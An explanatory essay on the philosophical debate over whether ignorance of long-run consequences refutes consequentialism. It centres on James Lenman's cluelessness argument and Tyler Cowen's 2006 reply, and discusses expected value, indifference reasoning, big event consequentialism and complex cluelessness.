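# Tyler Cowen's reply to James Lenman: does ignorance of the future refute consequentialism?

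## What is the objection that Cowen was answering?

Consequentialism is the view that we should judge acts solely or mainly by their consequences. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, counts only gains and losses in well-being. An old objection is that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman developed this objection into a systematic argument in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness", published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. He argued that consequentialism fails as a moral theory because nearly all the consequences of our acts are unknowable. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in 2006 with "The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism", published in *Utilitas*. He grants that small acts have large long-run effects that we cannot foresee, which he calls the epistemic problem, but denies that this refutes consequentialism. Later writers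 mostly speak of cluelessness, which means being unable to tell which of two acts has the better consequences overall.

### From a small kindness to a different history

Lenman's argument relies on how easily small events change which people are conceived. This is more radical than ordinary caution about side effects, which would not lead anyone to give up a moral theory. Hilary Greaves gives an example in *Cluelessness* (2016). You stop on your way home from work to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both your journeys, so you each delay or hurry other people by a few seconds, and they do the same to others. Some of these people were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is conceived. Everything that child does is then an effect of your stopping.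 The child also alters further conceptions, so the number of people who exist because you stopped grows with each generation.

Philosophers call an act that changes which people will later exist an identity-affecting act. Such acts can change the course of history even if most people have little effect on it, as Cowen points out, so long as a very few have a large one. Tolstoy held that impersonal forces move events and that even a Napoleon has no impact. But without Hitler, Lenin and Mao the twentieth century would probably have gone very differently, and a trivial change a few generations earlier could have prevented any of them from existing.

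Greaves argues that distant effects do not fade like the furthermost ripples on a pond, as the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart suggested, because the chain of altered conceptions widens with time. The effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If each unforeseen effect adds or subtracts one unit of value, with equal probability and independently of the rest, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects it is around 80 units, far more than a foreseen benefit of one unit. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another.

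The objection matters only if distant welfare counts. Cowen notes that with a high enough discount rate, most consequences stop mattering within about thirty years. He has defended low rates elsewhere and does not use discounting to answer the objection.

### Lenman's argument

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for a 2009 ethics course, reconstructs the reasoning as a series of steps. In slightly different words:

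1. Identity-affecting acts, and the acts that lead up to them, normally have massive and inscrutable effects.
2. Many of the morally weightiest acts are plainly identity-affecting, and a great many trivial acts lead up to others that are.
3. So the foreseeable consequences of all these acts are a drop in the ocean of their actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
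5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever know whether a morally significant act is right.
6. Hitler's starting the Holocaust was a dramatically identity-affecting act.
7. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly know whether Hitler acted wrongly.
8. But we can certainly know that he did.
9. So consequentialism is not true.

Killing, abortion and procreation are the obvious examples for the second step. Lenman illustrates the first with a story about a bandit called Richard, which Derek Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2021). Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany a century before the birth of Jesus. He kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim of compassion. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler, so by the standard of actual consequences, perhaps Richard should not have spared her. The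 Holocaust raises the reverse puzzle, because it changed who lived afterwards, and nobody can say whether those people will, over thousands of years, do more or less harm than the people who would otherwise have lived. Hardly anyone would treat this as a reason to doubt that the Holocaust was wrong.

One reply is to narrow what counts as a consequence. In everyday talk, we often treat a causal chain as broken once another person's free choice or a coincidence intervenes, and on that usage Hitler's crimes are not a consequence of Richard's mercy. But as the MIT handout observes, giving intervening choices so much weight would lose much of the original spirit of consequentialism. A consequentialist's reason to relieve a famine does not seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it.

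### Expected value, and why Lenman rejects it

Most consequentialists would rather give up the fourth step and judge acts by their expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of saving ten lives has an expected value of five lives.

Helping the old lady might lead to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, but for every story in which it does, there is a matching story in which walking on does. If each story has probability *p* and the dictator does harm *D*, helping adds *pD* of expected harm in one story and prevents *pD* in the other, so the two amounts cancel exactly. If the same holds for every unforeseeable effect, only the foreseeable effects make a difference to the comparison, and helping wins by its upfront benefit, the foreseeable and mostly short-run good that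 it does. The steps about Hitler also fail, because the foreseeable effect of the Holocaust was mass murder.

Lenman raises several objections to this reply between pages 353 and 359 of his article. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell goes through them in an online essay, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, and thinks they are confused.

Lenman's most technical complaint is that the equal probabilities seem to rest on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities we have no evidence to tell apart get equal probability. This rule notoriously contradicts itself unless there is a principled way of dividing up the possibilities. Suppose you know only that somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and that each book has a cover of a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of one half, but if you divide them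 into red, blue, green, yellow and so on, it gets much less. Many philosophers have abandoned the rule for this reason.

Chappell doubts that consequentialists need any such rule, because speculation about a future Hitler is no reason to revise the estimate that saving a child has an expected value of one life. That seems too quick. Somebody who was 90 per cent sure that helping the old lady would bring on the dictator, while admitting to having no evidence for it, would be making a mistake. Greaves concedes to Lenman that only some form of indifference reasoning can explain what the mistake is, and goes on to defend a restricted form. Elinor Mason is more pessimistic. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), she argues that we cannot defend the principle independently but cannot do without it in any kind of practical reasoning. If she is right, Lenman's objection applies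 to all practical reasoning, which is far more than he wanted.

Even if we grant the equal probabilities, Lenman thinks the foreseeable effects that remain are too slight to carry much weight. He illustrates this with a D-Day case, which Cowen retells at length. The Allies must choose between two French beaches for the invasion, and the war is close enough for their choice to have monumental consequences for civilisation. One beach is probably much better than the other, but the military evidence favours neither. The planners do know that landing at beach A will break a dog's leg, while landing at beach B will injure no dog. Everything else is equal in expected value, so the dog settles the matter. Lenman finds this hard to accept. He thinks the dog's suffering gives at best an extremely weak reason to choose beach B, because the comparison that really matters would far outweigh it if we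 could make it, and our ignorance of the larger considerations doesn't make that reason any stronger. He suggests that, by consequentialist standards, the foreseeable good in an ordinary rescue is about as small beside its unforeseeable effects as the dog's leg is beside the outcome of the war.

Chappell answers that the strength of a reason depends on "the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean", so a life is worth just as much when other lives are also at stake. The D-Day case cannot settle this dispute, because a dog's broken leg is fairly minor even when nothing else depends on the decision. Cowen thinks the case relies on the roughness of our comparisons, since a slight improvement to one side often doesn't settle which is better.

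We may assign an act's remote effects an expected value of zero because we know that nothing important will follow, or because we know that something enormous will follow but have no idea what. Lenman also calls it "surely a sophistry" to treat these two cases alike. Chappell accepts that they differ, but locates the difference in our attitudes, since the second should cause us anguish and make us wish for more information. It should also change what we do if we can investigate, but if we can't, it is hard to see what Lenman would have us do differently.

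A further objection is that some acts may be too trivial to have radical effects. If unknown effects dilute our reasons for acting, our reasons for these trivial acts would not be diluted, and consequentialists would have stronger reasons to do them than to save lives. That would be absurd, but it follows only if unknown effects do dilute our reasons, which Chappell denies.

A more general challenge behind these objections is why anyone who cares about actual results should go by expected value at all. Presumably they should because doing so leads to better results, but Lenman's point, as the MIT handout reports it, is that we are also clueless about whether it does so over the whole of history. Chappell borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's answer that it is sometimes right to take a safe option we know for certain is not the best one available, because the alternatives risk disaster.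 Expected value was never meant to identify the act with the best actual results, so Lenman cannot fault it for failing to do so.

### Must a moral theory be usable to be true?

Even if Lenman wins all these exchanges, a consequentialist can accept that we are widely ignorant of right and wrong and insist that the theory may still be true. Joe Slater (2026), in *The Journal of Ethics*, thinks that philosophers have not explored this option enough. Chappell supports it with a story about a magic box from the gods. Opening the box will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, and you cannot find out which. You therefore have no moral guidance about whether to open it, but it would be perverse to infer that holocausts do not matter.

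This answers the complaint that consequentialism is no guide to action. It does not answer the Hitler steps, which require no guidance from the theory and rest only on our knowing that Hitler acted wrongly. Dale Dorsey makes a more relevant comparison in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012). He argues that the argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles those who believe in a world independent of our minds. Someone who cannot refute the sceptic does not conclude that there is no such world. The parallel is imperfect, because the sceptic raises only the possibility of error, whereas the biology of conception gives us positive grounds for expecting large effects that we cannot foresee. A consequentialist who claims not to know whether Hitler acted wrongly is giving up a judgment that most of us hold more firmly than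 any moral theory.

Slater adds that the argument does not affect "closed scenarios", cases whose description rules out massive ramification. A choice made an hour before the end of the universe would presumably qualify. Slater does not expect either response to satisfy many readers. That is understandable, because most of the acts we want to judge happen in open scenarios.

### Do small acts leave a lasting mark?

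Lenman supposed that each act leads to one determinate future. He set chance aside, remarking that branching futures would "make matters even more intractable for consequentialists". Shiller argues that chance would make matters easier for them. If some events are genuinely chancy, sparing Angie did not guarantee Hitler. It left open a vast range of futures, nearly all without him, and killing her would have left open another. Her death would have ruled out Hitler himself, but someone just like him might have been about as likely either way. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle does not affect which card ends up there.

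Two large random samples from one population will resemble each other, and Shiller contends that the futures an ordinary act leaves open are effectively a random sample of those that were possible before. An act's distant effects depend on countless coincidences and on later events that are just as influential as the act itself. Suppose one coin lands heads 98 per cent of the time and another lands tails 98 per cent of the time, and someone tossing one of them switches coins whenever a toss goes against that coin's bias. The hundredth toss will match the first coin's bias a little under 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The samples of futures are also enormous. On Shiller's rough figures, the total welfare of a quintillion lives could take some 10^31 different values, while a deck of cards has about 10^67 possible orders. If each order led to a different future, one shuffle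 would yield around 10^36 futures for every level of value. Two alternative acts would therefore leave open almost the same spread of good and bad futures.

If the premises hold, that would remove most of Lenman's ocean of unforeseeable consequences. But Shiller allows that we do not know whether any events are genuinely chancy. The claim that the samples are as good as random is also less secure than the arithmetic, because it rests on our having no reason to expect a bias in either direction, which is close to the indifference reasoning that Lenman rejects. And a large sample protects against bad luck but not against a slight systematic bias. With a quintillion lives at stake, a bias of one part in a billion amounts to a billion lives.

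Chance also raises a separate problem for judging acts by their actual consequences. Alan Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, supposes that you help the old lady when you could have gone to the pub. To compare the two acts, we must ask what would have happened if you had gone. But if somebody had then tossed a coin, it is neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. The same applies to which children would later have been conceived, so there may be no fact, known or unknown, about which act was better. Determinism does not help much, because "going to the pub" does not specify the millisecond of your arrival, and a difference of a millisecond might determine whether the future contains saints or monsters. If Hájek is right, consequentialists have reason to drop the view described in the fourth step of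 Lenman's argument, regardless of what they can know.

### Is the problem peculiar to consequentialism?

Lenman prefers ethical theories that focus on agents' character and the qualities of their wills. Cowen quotes him describing such theories as "broadly Kantian or Aristotelian in spirit". On such a view, Richard's mercy can be admirable whoever Angie's descendants turn out to be. Lenman grants that invisible consequences matter, as earthquakes and meteor impacts do, but holds that agents should not ordinarily regard them as a moral concern.

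The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes the unknowable future as perhaps the most common objection to consequentialism, but he thinks other moral theories face the difficulty too. Greaves agrees, and says that Smart and Mason do as well, but that others, including Lenman, Cowen and Dorsey, appear to treat the problem as peculiar to consequentialism. The reason for extending it is that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. A believer in strict duties usually admits a duty to help others, and must then have some idea of what helps. Many also allow that a duty such as keeping a promise gives way when enough is at stake, and what is at stake includes the invisible effects unless the theory excludes them. A theory that makes rightness depend only on what the agent intends or expects does escape the problem. But a consequentialist who goes by expected value also judges acts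 by what the agent could expect, and Lenman does not accept that defence from consequentialists.

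## Can a large enough benefit outweigh ignorance of the future?

### The bomb in Manhattan

Cowen begins his reply with a suicide bomber about to detonate a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan. Stopping the bomber would save millions of lives, and Cowen thinks no reasonable person would argue against it, even though it would also change who is born afterwards, perhaps adding a future Hitler. The explosion might even have led to disarmament and turned out for the best, yet nobody would be relieved to hear that the bomb had gone off. For anyone unconvinced, he imagines an attack that devastates the whole United States, Western civilisation or the entire world, and finally a cosmological disaster that destroys 99.9999 per cent of all intelligent life in the universe. He considers it fatuous to stay neutral on the grounds that the survivors might go on to produce something more wonderful than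 what was lost.

Cowen gives three arguments about these cases, and only one depends on size. In that one, he argues that an upfront benefit must at some point be large enough to give us a persuasive reason to act, whatever the rest of history holds. Where that point lies is hard to say, because we are comparing the benefit with everything that will ever happen. Even the cosmological disaster may not be large on that scale. If one being in a million survived and the survivors then doubled their numbers twenty times, the population would be back where it started, with the rest of time still to come.

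Cowen also argues that the bomb would probably make the long run worse. It might encourage attacks on other cities or set off wider panics, and he sees no new good possibility that would balance these dangers. This argument assumes that we can know something about the distant future, and it would give us a reason to stop the bomber even if the death toll were modest. Chappell, in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), defends a general version he calls Value Correlation, which holds that acts that look good in the short run are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. He compares this to our default expectation that the future will resemble the past, and asks whether we should think a nuclear war as likely to prove good as bad. A commenter replied that the survivors of such a war might be more peaceful and resilient, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgment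 over that of someone who called the war good for that reason. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can settle this, but that none can settle whether to trust induction either. If he is right, the correlation supports acting for small benefits as well as large ones.

The remaining argument relies on the chance that the future is short, perhaps because an asteroid is about to strike the earth. Cowen accepts that we can't just assume a short future, since that would avoid the problem. But if the future is radically uncertain, we can't rule out a short one either, and if everything else is incalculable, that possibility should decide the matter. Suppose history has a 2 per cent chance of ending soon, and that otherwise an act's unforeseen effects make it about as likely to be worse than the alternative as better. An act with any upfront benefit is then better overall with probability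 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.51. The size of the benefit doesn't affect this probability, so the argument supports pulling one child out of a pond as much as it supports stopping the bomber.

The argument also needs a rule for what we cannot calculate. Let *q* be the chance of a short future, *B* the upfront benefit and *L* the expected long-run difference if history goes on. The expected gain is *qB* + (1 − *q*)(*B* + *L*). If *L* is zero, the gain is *B*, and the chance of a short future makes no difference to it. If *L* is incalculable, so is the total, unless we may drop the term containing *L* and act on *qB* alone. Cowen assumes that we may, and later writers have defended this step under the name of bracketing.

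Cowen's reply to Lenman is not meant to answer what he calls arguments from infinity, and he leaves open whether they succeed. If the universe contains infinite welfare, adding or removing any finite amount seems to leave the total unchanged. That would hold even for someone who knew every consequence of every act, so the problem does not depend on ignorance. A larger finite benefit would not help either, since two million lives are no closer to infinity than two. The reply requires only that the unknown effects be finite, even if their size is hard to estimate.

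### Mozart, Beethoven and the dog

Cowen also uses the size of benefits to explain why Lenman's D-Day case, in which a dog's broken leg decides between two landing beaches, seems persuasive. He suspects that we are reluctant to let the dog decide because of what he calls the Principle of Roughness: two complex options can be roughly equal in value and remain so after one is slightly improved. Suppose you judge Mozart and Beethoven to be roughly equal as composers, and somebody discovers a lovely two-minute piano piece by Beethoven. You don't have to conclude that Beethoven is now the better composer, though fifty new symphonies as good as the Fifth or the Ninth would probably settle the comparison. Exact comparisons are different, because if two sacks weigh precisely the same, adding one grain to either makes it heavier than the other. Where the principle applies, then, it counts against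 small benefits but not large ones. Cowen does not argue for the principle, but he notes that many people share the intuition.

In the composer example, the large amount of achievement on each side swamps the small addition. Cowen says the wide spread of possible outcomes on the beaches swamps the dog's welfare, so he extends the principle from complex values to uncertainty. This is part of what he means when he writes in the abstract that the epistemic argument tends to rely on "other principles altogether". He also suggests that we are unsure how to weigh a dog's welfare against a human being's, and that the uncertainty of the invasion adds to this doubt. To remove the doubt, he changes the example so that one landing will kill a hundred innocent civilians, whose deaths will make no difference to the war. He says the Allies should obviously choose the other beach.

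That seems right, but it is awkward for his extended principle. A hundred lives are tiny beside the outcome of a war that killed tens of millions, so if the spread of outcomes makes the dog's pain negligible, it should make the civilians' deaths almost as negligible. The two cases differ in how much the upfront harm matters in itself. This favours Chappell's earlier answer to Lenman, that a reason keeps its strength however much else is at stake. Doubt about the dog's value may explain why we hesitate, but it can't justify ignoring the dog, since a pain that matters even slightly can break an exact tie.

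The verdict about the civilians seems to hold even in a case that involves no killing. Suppose the fleet could rescue a hundred shipwrecked sailors on its way to one beach but not on its way to the other, and the admirals knew nothing else that favoured either beach. They should take the route that allows the rescue. This case avoids the objection that we react to the civilians because killing innocent people is wrong whatever the consequences, which would make the original case poor evidence about how consequences count.

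Chappell reports an argument by the philosopher Caspar Hare that gives a further reason to doubt that roughness carries over from composers to beaches. Imagine two holidays, one in the Alps and one by the sea, so different that you prefer neither. You would still prefer neither if somebody added $20 to one of them. Now suppose that the tickets are in two sealed bags, that you don't know which ticket is in which bag, and that one of the bags also contains $20. You should take the bag with the money, even though you know that you will have no preference once you have seen the tickets. As far as you can tell, each bag is equally likely to contain either holiday, so the $20 is the only reason to choose one bag over the other.

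When you compare Mozart with Beethoven, you know which composer is which. The Allies are more like somebody choosing between the bags, since either beach might turn out better. So even if the possible outcomes of the war are only roughly comparable, the dog can still be enough reason to prefer one beach. A commenter on Chappell's essay objected that Hare's advice violates the reflection principle, roughly the idea that you should defer to what you would think if you knew more. But your better-informed self would have no preference between the bags, and it isn't clear why you should copy that when you don't know what they know.

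### Big event consequentialism

Cowen concludes that when the future is very uncertain, we should give more weight to major consequences and less to minor ones. He calls this view big event consequentialism. Big events have significant practical importance and raise obvious moral issues, and well-meaning onlookers do not dispute their value. His examples include preventing the use of nuclear weapons, saving children from smallpox, reducing global poverty and spreading liberal democracy. Small events include a dog's broken leg and making American families $20 richer. He places events on a continuum, so small ones still count for something. In politics, the view means persisting with great aims despite incidental drawbacks, which "may be less important than we had thought". He adds that the aim must be good and the means suited to it, so the view does not support Mao's Great Leap Forward.

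The discount on small events is larger in less predictable societies. Much depends on who is in charge under a dictatorship, whereas the rule of law limits the harm that one madman can do. Cowen infers that small benefits deserve more weight in a constitutional democracy than under a dictator. They also deserved more weight in Greenland before widespread international travel than in central Europe, because changing who was born in Greenland might have had little effect elsewhere. These results are strange. A toothache hurts as much under a dictator as in a democracy, and it is hard to see why relieving it should matter less because nobody can predict what the regime will do next.

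### The chance of being right

Suppose, for illustration, that the unknown long-run difference between doing an act and not doing it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000,000 lives. The unforeseen effects will then come to less than a million lives in either direction about two-thirds of the time. An act that saves *S* lives upfront is better overall unless its unforeseen effects cause a net loss of at least *S* lives, so the probability that it is better is Φ(*S* / 1,000,000), where Φ(*z*) is the share of the distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above the mean.

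| Lives saved upfront | Chance that the act is better overall | Expected gain in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50004 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.504 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.84 | 1,000,000 |

Somebody who saves a hundred people has barely more than an even chance of having done the right thing, judged by actual consequences, while somebody who saves a million can be fairly confident of it. But because the unknown effects average out at zero, the expected gain equals the number of lives saved in both cases, so each life adds the same amount to expected value however many are saved.

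Even the chance of being right may not improve much in the Manhattan case. Suppose the future contains a quintillion unforeseen effects, each independently adding or subtracting one life with equal probability. Their total has a standard deviation of a billion lives, the square root of a quintillion, so saving two million people makes an act better overall with probability 0.5008. If we had to be confident about actual outcomes before acting on consequences, the size of the explosion would not by itself justify stopping the bomber. We would have to rely on the explosion's likely long-run harm or on the chance of a short future.

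Chappell does not think we need any such confidence. He calls effects about which we know nothing "simply silent", meaning that they give us no reason for or against any option. We may have reason to believe that other considerations would outweigh a child's life if we knew them. But "outweighing is not undermining", and since we have no grounds for expecting the unknown considerations to count against saving the child, they make no difference to what we should do. He draws on Hare's view that a reason for doing one thing rather than another must be something that can be said for the first and not for the second. Our ignorance applies equally to both. On this view, small benefits count in full, and consequentialists need not require a benefit to reach a minimum size.

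Cowen accepts part of this. He says that when forecasts become less certain, they do so for both options, and the value of the lives saved upfront remains. Yet he thinks greater uncertainty might still require a larger benefit, because of roughness. This view may be tempting because, as the table shows, more uncertainty reduces our chance of being right, but that chance is a poor guide to action. A one in ten chance of saving a thousand people is worth more than the certainty of saving one, although it will turn out worse nine times out of ten.

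Lenman would object that this assumes expected value, the standard he questions. One standard defence is that maximising expected value almost certainly does best over a long enough series of independent choices. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reports a general consensus that such arguments fail, partly because it is unclear why they should matter to somebody who does not face that long run. Decision theorists now rely more on theorems showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of something. But Tarsney points out that these theorems do not require us to maximise the expected number of lives saved, because they allow each further life to count for less or more than the one before. We can instead defend small benefits with stochastic dominance, a weaker and much less controversial principle. One option stochastically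 dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets for a fair coin toss, one paying $1 for heads and the other $2 for tails. The tails ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, but it dominates because both tickets have an even chance of paying at least $1 and only the tails ticket can pay $2. The choice between helping an old lady and walking on has the same structure. Helping her will turn out worse in many possible histories. But if the unforeseen effects have the same spread of probabilities either way, the benefit to her shifts the whole spread upwards, so helping dominates however small the benefit is. This still depends on the equal probabilities that Greaves defends and Lenman rejects.

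Uncertainty can even strengthen the case for a small benefit. Many people refuse a gamble that gives them an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, and refusing is consistent with stochastic dominance if the gamble is all they face. But in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) prove that accepting the gamble stochastically dominates refusing it if the person's wealth is already uncertain for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of at least $200 and a logistic or Laplace distribution, two common bell-shaped distributions. In general, the background uncertainty must be independent of the gamble, and very bad outcomes must not become rare too quickly, a condition that the normal distribution fails. The theorem is about money, but Tarsney derives a similar result for choices in general, and argues that anyone who cares about the total value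 in the world faces background uncertainty of the required kind. Cowen's view suggests the opposite, since he holds that small benefits become less important as the background becomes more uncertain.

### Do small benefits add up?

A large benefit is often just many small ones added together. Cowen raises this point himself, noting that lifting a billion people out of poverty one at a time is no less valuable than lifting them all out at once. If so, it is hard to see why we should give the large benefit extra weight but discount the small ones. Cowen gives two answers.

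One is that we sometimes face a choice in isolation, so it doesn't matter what the small benefit would have added up to if combined with others. This is true of some choices, but it makes the importance of a benefit depend on how we group our acts. Using the table's figures, suppose ten thousand people can each save a hundred lives. Considered alone, each act has a 0.50004 chance of being better overall, so on Cowen's view each person should treat the benefit as minor. Together they would save a million lives. If a single act is already enough to remix the whole future, as Lenman supposes, ten thousand acts can hardly remix it more thoroughly. The chance that doing all of them is better than doing none is then about 0.84, the same as for one act that saves a million.

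Giving extra weight to big events can also lead to more deaths. Suppose each life counts for a fifth more when it is saved as part of a big event. One act that saves a million people then outranks 11,000 separate acts that save a hundred each. The separate acts would save 100,000 more people, and it is hard to justify ranking them lower only because the rescues are spread out.

Cowen's other answer is that some large benefits have lexical priority over small ones, which means that no amount of the small benefits can outweigh the large one. Perhaps no number of dogs' broken legs would be as bad as the loss of civilisation, and no number of slight headaches as bad as a smaller number of agonising deaths. Cowen needs this priority to hold only for the comparisons that come up in policy, not absolutely.

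Many people find these examples plausible, but they do not help with the cases that matter most here. A hundred lives and a million lives are the same kind of good, so neither can have lexical priority over the other. At $20 for each of a hundred million families, the total is two billion dollars, which could pay for a good deal of the poverty relief that Cowen counts as a big event. Where lexical priority does hold, it would hold equally if we could foresee everything, so our ignorance of the future does not strengthen it.

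Uncertainty makes lexical priority harder to apply. In a footnote, Cowen distinguishes the claim that no number of broken legs outweighs civilisation from the claim that we should accept any number of them to make its survival slightly more likely. He says intuitions about the first claim do not automatically carry over to the second. If we accept the second claim, lesser goods will almost never affect what we should do, because nearly any choice might slightly change civilisation's prospects. If we reject it, we have to weigh small benefits against small risks to civilisation in the ordinary way, and those benefits count for as much as they did before.

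## Is a slight clue enough when the clues point both ways?

### Slight knowledge of large consequences

Cowen's second argument does not depend on the size of the upfront benefit. In Lenman's D-Day case, the planners know nothing about which beach is better for defeating the Nazis, and the only difference they can foresee is a dog's broken leg. Cowen replies that we are hardly ever so ignorant. He changes the case so that beach A will be better for the campaign if a windstorm blows up on the day. Windstorms are very rare in France at that time of year, and without one the planners still have no idea which beach is better. Cowen concludes that they should land at beach A.

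Very little knowledge is enough to make one option better in expectation. Suppose the chance of a storm is one in a thousand, and landing at beach A in a storm would save 100,000 more lives than landing at the other beach. If the beaches have equal expected value when there is no storm, beach A has an advantage of 100 expected lives, even though the chance that it is the better beach rises only from 0.5 to 0.5005. Cowen compares political judgment to betting on a slightly crooked roulette wheel that favours the number two, which is the best bet although it will usually lose.

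Cowen considers two ways of describing what we know about the future. A Bayesian represents beliefs as probabilities, which show up in the bets a person would accept. Someone who claims to have "no idea" whether a Middle Eastern policy will work would still take some odds on its success and refuse others. On this view, Lenman's case requires the two beaches to have exactly the same odds, which will seldom be true of real choices. Under Knightian uncertainty, we cannot assign probabilities to some events. Cowen answers that this uncertainty still comes in degrees, since having no idea what your birthday surprise will be is different from having no idea about intelligent life on other planets. He infers that we will often have some idea, however vague, of which beach is better. That doesn't follow, because you can know a good deal about what might happen without knowing which option is better.

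Cowen then asks whether greater uncertainty could make a slight clue worthless. In his example, a bioterror attack has infected a million American children with smallpox, and doctors have two experimental remedies. Either might cure from 300,000 to 600,000 children, but one is slightly more likely to cure more, so the doctors should use it. If the range widens so that either remedy might cure none of the children or all of them, the doctors should still use the one that looks better. Nobody would advise them to pursue some other goal because of the added uncertainty. If one remedy cures 5,000 more children on average, widening the range doesn't change that advantage. Cowen concludes that Lenman's case gets its force from a complete lack of information about major consequences, and that more uncertainty adds little to it.

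He seems right about the width of the range, but the remedies are a poor model of the distant future. Doctors can count the children they cure, but nobody can check an act's effects over a thousand years. The clue also concerns only the upfront benefit, so it is no evidence of what will follow from having more children alive.

Joanna Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, gives a statistical reason to think that we have clues about the long run too. She argues that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and recommends strategies based on them. A strategy can be a rule, an attempt to maximise expected value or a character trait, such as affection for one's friends. The average of many die rolls is predictable, even though no single roll is, because the small influences on each roll cancel out. Similarly, a strategy with a 51 per cent chance of producing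 the better outcome each time has about a 98 per cent chance of doing better more often than not over 10,000 independent occasions.

Burch-Brown accepts that this reasoning applies only to events that behave as if they had an underlying probability distribution, and that it is hard to say exactly when they do. We also need evidence that the tendency exists. We can learn from experience which strategies do well over years or decades, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that feedback about very long-term consequences is much harder to get. And repetition averages out only independent errors. If a policy has the same unnoticed side effect every time, repeating it 10,000 times makes the total side effect 10,000 times larger.

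### Cancelling in fact and in expectation

Greaves distinguishes two senses in which one act can be better than another. An act is objectively better if its actual consequences are better, and subjectively better if its consequences have higher expected value given the agent's credences (degrees of belief). For each sense, she asks whether unforeseeable effects would reverse a judgment based on foreseeable ones.

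An act's unforeseeable effects could easily reverse a judgment about its actual consequences. Their sum behaves like a random walk, a running total that rises or falls by chance at each step and is unlikely to end up near zero. Greaves makes the same point about an act that changes which child is conceived. The difference in value between what one child does in life and what another would have done is very likely to exceed the value of helping an old lady across a road.

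Expected value is different, provided that some principle of indifference makes the matching stories about distant disasters equally likely. Greaves grants Lenman that the unrestricted principle is false, but points out that almost any true principle is a special case of some natural generalisation that is false. She thinks the true principle here is narrower. If you know only that somebody is about to toss a coin, and not whether the coin is fair, it seems that your credence in heads must be one half. Medicine relies on similar reasoning. To work out from a trial how likely a drug is to help, we need a probability to start from, and we usually start with a "flat" one that favours no hypothesis. Anybody who gave up all indifference reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Greaves cannot yet say exactly how to restrict the principle, but she thinks we can recognise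 clear cases, and that the old lady's is one.

Elinor Mason had already defended the principle in another way. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, she suggests treating it as the philosopher P. F. Strawson treated induction, as part of what it is to be rational. Nobody can justify induction to someone who rejects all of it, and we don't usually think this makes induction unreasonable. Greaves defends a narrower principle than Mason does. It covers only cases with matching counterparts, so how much it achieves depends on how common those cases are.

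### Did Cowen think that effects cancel?

Greaves says in a footnote that Cowen thinks cancelling adequately refutes the cluelessness worry, at least for "big" actions. By cancelling, she means that an act's unforeseen effects actually add up to almost nothing, which the random walk makes very unlikely. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, and Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, also attribute a cancelling argument to Cowen.

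Cowen's article does not support this reading. He accepts that random effects will sometimes cancel, and that later traffic lights may undo the effects of how you drive. But he says "we cannot count on all or even most perturbations to cancel out". He writes that Europe would be a very different place today if Hitler's great-great-grandfather had bent down to pick one more daisy.

The misreading may come from Cowen's discussion of smallpox, where he sets the definite good of curing children against a radical remixing of the future "on both sides of the equation". There he compares our uncertainty about two options. The remark fits the view that unforeseen effects make no difference to expected value, but he never states that view or the principle of indifference behind it. He even says that equal odds for the two beaches would be a very special relationship. His text does support the claims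 that a large enough upfront benefit can justify an act despite our uncertainty, and that we usually know at least a little about major consequences. Burch-Brown is closer to the text when she says he holds that cluelessness undermines only small-scale actions.

### When there is fog as well as wind

Cowen is right that we seldom have exactly equal evidence for two options. But evidence on both sides can leave us worse placed to choose than no evidence at all. Suppose fog would favour beach B as much as a windstorm would favour beach A. The planners have some reason to expect each kind of weather, but no way to compare the two chances. They know more than when they had heard only about the wind, but they no longer have a reason to prefer beach A overall. They can't appeal to indifference and treat the two chances as equal, because the case for fog and the case for wind rest on different evidence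 and are not symmetrical.

Greaves calls this kind of predicament complex cluelessness. It has three conditions:

1. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other.
2. We have some reasons to think the reverse.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

In simple cluelessness, each unforeseeable effect could follow from either act in precisely analogous ways. In discussing expected value, Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable, however improbable, if we have clear overall reason to think it more likely given one act than another. The windstorm on its own gives us such a reason, so it is a case of neither simple nor complex cluelessness. Adding the fog removes that reason.

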